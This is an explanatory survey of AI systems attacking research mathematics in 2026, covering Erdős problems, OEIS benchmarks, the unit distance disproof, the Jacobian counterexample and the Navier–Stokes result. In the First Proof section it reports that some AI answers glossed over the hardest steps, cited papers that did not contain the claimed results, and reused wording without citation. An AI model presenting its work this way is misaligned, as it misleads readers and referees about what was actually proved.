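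### The other four solutions

Problem 74 is about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and it is bipartite if two colours are enough to give the ends of every edge different colours. Suppose that deleting at most f(n) edges is enough to make any n points of a graph, with the edges between them, bipartite. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that, however slowly f(n) grows, some such graph needs infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. The proof deletes edges in stages until the graph is bipartite, then restores them in reverse order, controlling where it uses the third colour.

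Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs of different numbers in a set. For {1, 3, 5}, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and the primes are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that a set of n numbers produces at least a constant times log n primes, and Erdős later asked for a proof that the number of these primes grows faster than log n. Astra's three arguments give lower bounds proportional to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), all far above log n for large n. Because the bounds differ, the arguments are probably not just rewordings of a single proof.

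Problem 548 is the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture that every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, where k is at most n. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. For k = 3, the conjecture means that a graph with more than n/2 edges has two edges that meet at a point.

Bloom calls Astra's proof of problem 548 "surprisingly short and elegant". It lists the n points in every possible order and counts how often the first point shares an edge with a later one. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge can supply the first point in two ways, its other end can take any of n − 1 positions, and the remaining points can go in any order. An inductive argument shows that if the graph does not contain the tree, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. So

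2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!,

which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

Problem 571 concerns the maximum number of edges a graph with n points can have without containing a given bipartite graph. For some bipartite graphs, this maximum grows like n^α for a fixed exponent α. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction α from 1 up to, but not including, 2 occurs as such an exponent. Mathematicians had proved this for many families of fractions, and Astra proved it for every fraction in this range. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five solutions and expects it will take time to understand how the proof relates to earlier work.

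Neglect is a poor explanation for problem 548, since mathematicians had already proved many special cases of the conjecture. But its proof is short enough for a specialist to follow easily, and Bloom describes the arguments for problems 74 and 126 as elementary. So far these solutions fit human-level reasoning better than superhuman understanding, though problem 571 could prove to be an exception once experts have understood its proof.

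### Less studied conjectures

Models do much better on more obscure problems. Adamczewski's benchmark, OEIS Open, contains 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues had translated these conjectures into Lean. They asked a language model to choose interesting conjectures that were not famous. The encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequences in 47% of the conjectures, and Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention.

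With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the set, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Each model ran in a simple agent with a few tools. AlphaProof Nexus, which used a much more elaborate search but a slightly older language model, had resolved 9% at a similar cost.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43% to 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. With $300 per conjecture, they solved none of Bloom's 68. A model's success rate on "open problems" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the problems were chosen.

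Adamczewski reports an average cost of $6 to $10 per resolved conjecture, depending on the model. These figures appear to leave out failed attempts. Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures at about $10 each and failed on 345. If each failure used the full $50, the total cost was about $18,700, or $127 per solution. This is still far less than the $10,000 for a solution in FrontierMath Erdős.

In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name on about 3,800 questions taken directly from research papers. The system ran several language-model agents on each question without human guidance and flagged 485 promising answers. They estimate that 214 of these answers solved the problem, a success rate of 5.6% across all the questions, but they based the estimate partly on assessments by language models.

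Their strictest count covers 420 questions from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged 41 promising answers. The researchers report only the four that they had checked carefully and the papers' authors had confirmed, about 1% of the questions. For two of the four, those authors checked the main idea but not the whole proof. The true rate could be higher, because nobody systematically reviewed the answers that Bolzano did not flag.

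### Unpublished problems with known proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have recently solved but not published, so a model can't have read the solutions. For the second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They ran four systems themselves, allowed no human help, and had about 30 experts judge the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them.

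Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. This count combines the best results of all four systems, so it is not the success rate of any single one. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

According to the referees' reports, the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof from the contributor's earlier paper, and several answers used that paper's wording and labels without citing it. Many answers explained routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

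*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) summarises the third round, published in October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems, Astra seven, MerLean four and Siege three. Humanize, which uses openly available models, solved none. The problems differed from those in June, so the scores do not measure how much the systems had improved.

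Astra's seven out of ten here is consistent with its two out of 68 on Bloom's list. At least one specialist can solve a problem with a known eight-page proof, whereas some of the conjectures on Bloom's list may need a much longer argument or an idea that nobody has had.

### Better models and more attempts

Extra computation can make up for a weaker model on some problems. In OEIS Open, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29% of the smaller set with $200 per conjecture, about the same rate as Opus 4.8 achieved on the full set with $50 per conjecture. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off.

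Feedback can matter more than the amount of search. Firsching and colleagues also tested systems on 100 statements, most of which had known proofs. Giving AlphaProof 16 times as many search steps raised its score from 43.1% to 48.7%. The score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, rose from 26.5% to 62% when it could use Lean to check and correct its work.

On Bloom's conjectures, success depended on the choice of model at the budget he and Adamczewski set. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. The four other models tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of success, all eight would have failed only 0.4% of the time, so Astra was almost certainly better at these two problems.

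The number of attempts the other models would have needed is unknown. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all eight would fail 43% of the time, and a 90% chance of solving one problem would require about 22 attempts. At $300 each, those 22 attempts would cost $6,600, while none of Astra's successful attempts on either problem cost more than $271.

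## The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem, problem 90, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured an answer. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved the conjecture. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplified and assessed the proof. Bloom could not include the problem in his list of 68 open conjectures because the model had already settled it.

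### The square grid

Five points in the plane can form at most seven pairs at distance 1. For large n, nobody can calculate the maximum number of such pairs among n points, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains why with the Pythagorean theorem. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they differ by five steps in one direction, or by three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance 1. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². On a 16 × 16 grid, the pairs at distance 1 are as follows:

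| Spacing | Neighbours of a point far from the edge | Pairs at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The last spacing gives fewer pairs than the second because more of the neighbours fall outside the grid. With the best spacing for each n, the number of pairs is at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. As n grows, log log n slowly grows without limit, so the extra exponent shrinks to zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, which mathematicians write as an upper bound of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero. He could prove only a bound of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at no more than two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to order n^(4/3), which is still the best known.

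### Why experts expected a proof

Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. None had improved on the grid in almost 80 years. Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had shown that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

A related theorem also seemed to support the unit distance conjecture. Since n points form about n²/2 pairs, the conjecture implies that they must have nearly n different distances between them, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved by another method. Although a false conjecture can have true consequences, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that this result persuaded him that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too.

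Erdős always believed the conjecture, though he offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Bloom thinks most people therefore tried to prove it. The problem got plenty of attention, but perhaps few people looked for a counterexample, which may explain why nobody had found one. The decades of failed attempts at a proof are therefore poor evidence of how hard the conjecture was to disprove.

### Many factors from one prime

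The counterexample generalises the grid. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Such numbers are called Gaussian integers, and the squared length of a + bi is a² + b². Some primes split into two factors among them:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number with squared length 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and multiplying each by 1, i, −1 and −i gives the 16 neighbours.

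Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but also moves them further away. With 5, 13, 17 and 29, a point has 64 neighbours, each about 179 grid steps away, so the grid must be several hundred steps wide to contain most of them. The primes get larger so quickly that the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

A number field is a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, since a + bi needs two. Every field has its own integers, and in a field of degree 2f one prime can split into as many as 2f factors. In the fields the model used, these factors form f mirror-image pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations for a single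 prime. Erdős got more combinations by adding primes in a fixed field, whereas the model got them by enlarging the field with the same primes.

Dividing a combination by its mirror image gives a number of length 1. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up.

### Endless towers of fields

In larger fields, the factors of a prime are often not numbers but ideals, which multiply in much the same way. The ideals of a field fall into h classes, and the ratio of two ideals corresponds to a number only if they belong to the same class. At least one class must contain 1/h or more of the combinations, and comparing those with one another gives a different number of length 1 for each. Using powers of the prime up to the k-th raises the choices for each pair of factors from 2 to k + 1, so the field contains at least

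(k + 1)^f / h

usable numbers of length 1. If h grew too quickly with f, it would cancel the gain.

The class number h is at most the field's discriminant, which measures how thinly its integers are spread. The proof therefore needs infinitely many fields whose discriminants grow no faster than a fixed number raised to the degree. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to obtain such fields from a tower, a sequence in which each field contains the one before. The symmetries of the tower form a group with d generators (symmetries that produce all the others) and r relations (equations the generators satisfy). If r is at most d²/4, the group is infinite and the tower never ends.

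In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, d is 5 and r is at most 6, just below 25/4 = 6.25. This allows one relation to make the prime 101 split completely in every field of the tower. The class number is then at most 510,510^(2f), where 510,510 is the product of the primes up to 17. Any k + 1 larger than 510,510² is enough to outgrow this bound, but the proof sets k to about 7.6 × 10^17 to cover other losses.

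### Back to the plane

The integers of a large field get arbitrarily close together when drawn directly in the plane. The numbers a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers, do the same on a line. For example, 7 − 5√2 is about −0.07. Each such number can be given a second coordinate by changing the sign of √2, which for 7 − 5√2 gives 7 + 5√2, or about 14.07. The pairs of coordinates form a regular lattice in two dimensions, and only finitely many pairs have both coordinates within a given distance of zero. Dropping the second coordinate from those pairs leaves a finite set of distinct points on the line.

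The counterexample does this with points that have f complex coordinates and form a lattice in 2f dimensions. It keeps the lattice points whose coordinates all lie in a fixed window, then drops all but one coordinate of each. Scientific American calls the result a flattened "shadow" of the lattice. In these fields, known as CM fields, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. A unit step is therefore short in every dimension and can land on another point in the window. Some steps leave the window, but a large k compensates for them.

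Suppose there are n points, where n is about B^f, and a typical point has A^f neighbours at distance 1, with A and B fixed as f grows. A typical point then has about n^(log A/log B) neighbours. If A were 2 and B were 1,000, the exponent would be about 0.1 for every f, so the number of pairs at distance 1 would grow like n^1.1, which the conjecture ruled out.

### How large n must be

The proved exponents are much smaller. OpenAI's proof shows only that some exponent above 1 is possible, and the simplified version gives 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon raised this to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026).

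Small examples of the construction show no advantage over a square grid. Understanding AI drew a set of 1,345 points built in a similar way, which has 5,916 pairs at distance 1, while an ordinary square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

By a rough calculation, Sawin's bound overtakes the grid only when n has about 10^21 digits. For large n, the best grid gives each point about n^(0.69/log log n) neighbours, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That exponent falls below Sawin's 0.014 only when log log n passes about 49. The bound from the simplified proof overtakes the grid only when the number of digits in n itself has about 5 × 10^36 digits. Other arrangements might beat the grid at much smaller n.

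### How the model found it

OpenAI describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or connect it to software for searching proof strategies. Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, points out that OpenAI's paper has no human authors. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

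OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, found that most of it was attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. In one passage, the model wrote that the best arrangements might need numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples".

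The tools for the disproof were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with the required splitting. Victor Wang thinks, based on the chain of thought, that the model used the work on towers. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related results. The model may therefore have retrieved the tools, but no known paper contained the counterexample.

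OpenAI's announcement does not name the model. It also omits the number of Erdős problems in the test, the results on the others, and the number of attempts before the first success. Wood similarly complains that the result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of inference compute. Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest budget, so the proof was not a fluke at that budget.

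### How mathematicians judged it

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Bloom was impressed, but less so once he learned that the result was a counterexample extending Erdős's own construction. He noted that it supplies none of the new geometric tools a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

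Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not claim that this had happened.

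Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For this disproof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the next to generalise the grid. Sawin suggested another hint, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Experts might need more hints than these, but Gowers thinks the list would be fairly short. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer list.

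Bloom lists what had to come together for a person to find the counterexample. A good mathematician had to:

- spend significant time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture
- believe that other number fields were worth a long exploration
- know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory could supply them.

The third condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Sawin explains that for any fixed field, the natural calculation gives Erdős's bound again. The calculation gives no reason to expect that a larger degree would help.

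Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. It requires interdependent choices about the size of the primes, the size of the window and how completely the primes should split. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such approaches for longer without becoming overwhelmed.

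Shankar gives the model more credit. He considers the argument a very "human" though extremely ingenious proof, and takes it as evidence that current models can have original ideas and carry them out.

### Improvement and rediscovery

Human mathematicians quickly improved the proof, and Sawin had raised the exponent to 1.014 by the time OpenAI made its announcement. He allowed primes that split only partly, which made many more small primes available, and used a sharper bound on the class number. He also showed that this form of the argument cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, which is short of the upper bound of 4/3. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper by Emmerich on optimising such bounds, so 1.014 may no longer be the record.

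Other models could apparently find a counterexample too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* relays a claim by Anthropic employees that their company's model, Mythos, found one with a "cute, simple proof". Several isolated copies of Mythos worked on the problem, one copy summarised their ideas, and further copies continued from the summary. The copies often took a different approach from OpenAI's model, but reportedly found its approach too. Litt judged the Mythos result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

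This is weaker evidence than the original success. Anthropic's staff reported it after OpenAI's announcement, when they knew that a counterexample existed. Even if nobody told Mythos, this knowledge could have affected how long the staff kept trying and which outputs they examined. Understanding AI provides similarly limited evidence about GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public. It reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got the model to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. If both reports are right, the ability was not unique to OpenAI's internal model, and part of what GPT-5.5 lacked was a direction to try.

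### The sum-product problem

Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days, including one concerning the sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Szemerédi. The conjecture is about how many different sums and how many different products can be made from two members of a set of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. The conjecture was that the two counts cannot both be low for a large set, and that for a set of n numbers at least one must be n^(2−o(1)).

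Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov also disproved the sum-product conjecture over the reals, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Lemley and Chew later showed, in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026), that the conjecture holds for sets built this way if they all come from one number field. For those sets, if the number of products is substantially below n², the number of sums approaches n²/2, the maximum possible. As with unit distances, the counterexample works only because the degree of the fields grows.

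The transfer shows that the counterexample contained a reusable idea. However, Sawin tried to extend it to the number of distinct distances in the plane and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both. For distinct distances, a suitable prime improves the count only by a factor of about 1 + 1/p, where p is its size, instead of doubling it. This gain is too small to offset the larger discriminants needed to control the primes.

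### Whether the idea was beyond experts

The model's breadth of knowledge and persistence explain this result better than superhuman search of the kind FunSearch carried out. No program scored partial constructions, so the model had to judge for itself which ideas deserved more work. Few people knew both the geometric problem and the theory of towers, and those who did had little reason to spend weeks trying to refute a conjecture that almost everyone believed. But breadth and persistence do not explain why the model chose to let the degree grow, since Sawin's calculation gave people no reason to try that.

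Wood thinks the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if they had set out to find one a month earlier and had worked on it for as long as they spent on the model's proof. Her judgement benefits from hindsight, because her imagined team has the right mix of specialists, which nobody could have known to assemble, and already knows to look for a counterexample. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

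Tsimerman's own attempt is better evidence because it came before the solution. Tsimerman, an expert, had already thought of increasing the degree but set the idea aside as unpromising and laborious. The GPT-5.5 report also suggests that the missing step was small, since a weaker model could reportedly complete the argument after a hint. How strong this evidence is depends on what the hint contained.

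In a loose sense, the model understood before any expert did that fields of growing degree give more unit distances than the grid, but the same could be said of anyone who proves a new theorem. Within weeks, experts understood the argument, simplified it and applied it to another famous problem, which suggests that they had lacked a fact rather than an ability. This is evidence against superhuman understanding, though it is not decisive.

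The model may still have had better judgement than the experts about where to look. Shankar thinks its preference for counterexamples reflects some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition toward constructions. A model with good intuition would try to disprove false conjectures more often than true ones, a difference that a predisposition alone would not produce. The chains of thought from the other Erdős problems in OpenAI's test could help distinguish the two, but the company's announcement includes only the one for this problem.

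## Proofs and counterexamples for famous conjectures in 2026

Between July and November 2026, mathematicians and AI companies announced results on the Jacobian conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Almost every mathematician knows these three problems by name, whereas the unit distance conjecture is famous mainly in combinatorics. OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts at once.

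Most of the public account of how AI systems produced these results comes from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced both the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof, and was a party to the dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes. Other people have checked much of the mathematics, but few of them could check the account of how it was produced.

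### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, with each entry a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that different inputs close to that point give different outputs. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere. Such a map would never give the same output for two different inputs. The one-variable case is easy to prove because the determinant is the ordinary derivative, and only a linear polynomial such as 2x + 3 has a nonzero constant derivative.

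Academics spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87 Year Old Mathematical Conjecture*. On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample of 216 characters on X. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
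- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the outputs are

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

By 21 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They also extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, the case Liu says experts mostly care about.

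In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao explains the map by starting with polynomial multiplication. The multiplication map sends a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q to their product LQ. Different pairs can have the same product. For example, the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, since any of its factors can serve as L. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to L. Once the scale of L and Q is fixed, the map is therefore invertible near every such pair, though not overall.

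The pairs that meet these conditions form a curved four-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice, and a polynomial change of coordinates turns one kind of slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

### How the counterexample was found

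Tao thinks the map is unlikely to have been found by brute force. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have at most 360 coefficients in total, while a determinant of degree 18 has about 1,300 that must cancel. But the map has a symmetry that would have made a restricted search much easier: replacing x, y and z with x/t, ty and t²z multiplies the three outputs by t², t and 1/t. The determinant of any map with this symmetry can contain only powers of xy and x²z and their products, which leaves fewer than 40 terms to cancel. Someone who guessed the symmetry might have found the map with a modest search.

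Nobody outside the project knows how the model arrived at the map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. In his announcement, he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the map, according to Ramos and colleagues. On the forum Hacker News, one commenter complained that the two mathematicians had decided not to share their conversation with the model. Another, j2kun, relayed a claim that the map grew out of a 1999 example by the mathematician Vitushkin that uses rational functions. That claim came from someone's conversation with Claude, so it is little more than speculation.

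In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a forum user who is not a mathematician describes getting Fable to find a counterexample again. The user gave it hints, such as to work in three dimensions and to look for a map that sends three points to the same point. By Gowers's measure, a short list of hints suggests that the counterexample was not far from existing knowledge. But the user took these hints from the finished answer, and much of the original difficulty was in choosing them without it.

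### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

with the further condition that the fluid does not compress. The left side is the acceleration of a piece of fluid. Viscosity tends to smooth out differences in speed. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can still reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

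The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. Its official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B claim that, with no outside force, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever. Statements C and D claim that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. The two statements in each pair differ only in whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats in identical boxes.

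The force f has to stay smooth even as the flow blows up, so allowing a force does not make the problem trivial. One could write down any flow that blows up and define f as whatever balances the equation, but f would normally become infinite too. In a valid solution, the enormous terms in the equation have to cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed most of a method for this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they add together infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. By 2023 they had used it to produce blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their combined force was rough, though, because an infinite sum of smooth functions need not be smooth. Every term of

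sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 4x)/4 + …

has slope 1 at x = 0, for example, so the slope of the whole sum there is infinite. The remaining step was to build a cascade whose combined force stayed smooth.

### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved statements C and D. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company also explains how its staff ran the search:

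1. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, giving statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.
2. They also assigned easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.
3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model.
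4. They had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the others. The group that succeeded had received such a summary.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version, which is about 230,000 lines long according to Liu.

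The Navier–Stokes work took 10,000 agents, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, an average of 13 million tokens per agent. If every agent had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined time would have been about a century, but many joined partway through, so the actual total was lower. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

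According to OpenAI, people decided where to direct the effort and the agents produced the mathematics. Staff made an important decision when they recognised, before they had a Navier–Stokes proof, that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes the most promising target. OpenAI has not reported how well a smaller group, or one without the shared summaries, would have done.

Liu helped build three smaller systems that give some evidence about the value of organising agents, and compares each with a model working alone. Rethlas pairs an agent that writes proofs with one that referees them. The writer keeps its notes between drafts, while the referee starts afresh each time with only the draft and its references. They repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. Danus adds more agents, which share a growing network of checked facts, and Pharos is a version of Danus for stronger models.

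| Problem | Model alone | Organised agents |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A question about matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
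| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: new proof in 20 hours |

Liu selected these examples, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They do suggest that the same model, or a closely related one, can go further when some copies propose arguments and others criticise them, much as a mathematician and a careful referee divide the work.

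### Disputes over Navier–Stokes

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released proofs of blowup for several related equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their progress had started the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort. They had planned to spend longer improving their papers, and Buckmaster called one of them "AI slop" and apologised for it.

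Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its new model had trained on them, though he did not accuse the company of using them. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It initially added that it could not rule out an indirect benefit from anonymised usage data. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later gave a more definite finding about its own data, saying that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, including through training.

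OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in August, after it released Astra's results on ten open problems, along with Lean proofs. According to Liu, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who were on neither team. Quanta reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the pair's work and that both appear to have found the missing step, a cascade with a smooth force. If so, people had already found the main idea, and the models finished a programme that the two specialists had pursued for years. But OpenAI's Euler proof needed no force, so the agents did more there than repeat what Buckmaster and Alpöge had done.

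Mathematicians also disputed whether the Lean statement faithfully captures the informal problem, a question a proof checker cannot settle. Another objection is that OpenAI solved the less interesting half of the problem. Proving Statement C satisfies the official rules, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a claimed proof of blowup for the unforced equations, produced with heavy AI assistance and accompanied by a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had checked the proof independently, and the pair had not released its numerical part. If the proof is correct, it refutes statement A or B and answers the question that interested mathematicians most. It would also be a stronger result than OpenAI's, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force.

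### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written after attempting about 4,000 problems. Liu reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results and list OpenAI as the sole author. If each family answers one problem, the claimed success rate is about 9%. Comparing this rate with those from fixed-budget trials would require knowing how OpenAI chose the problems and how much it spent on each.

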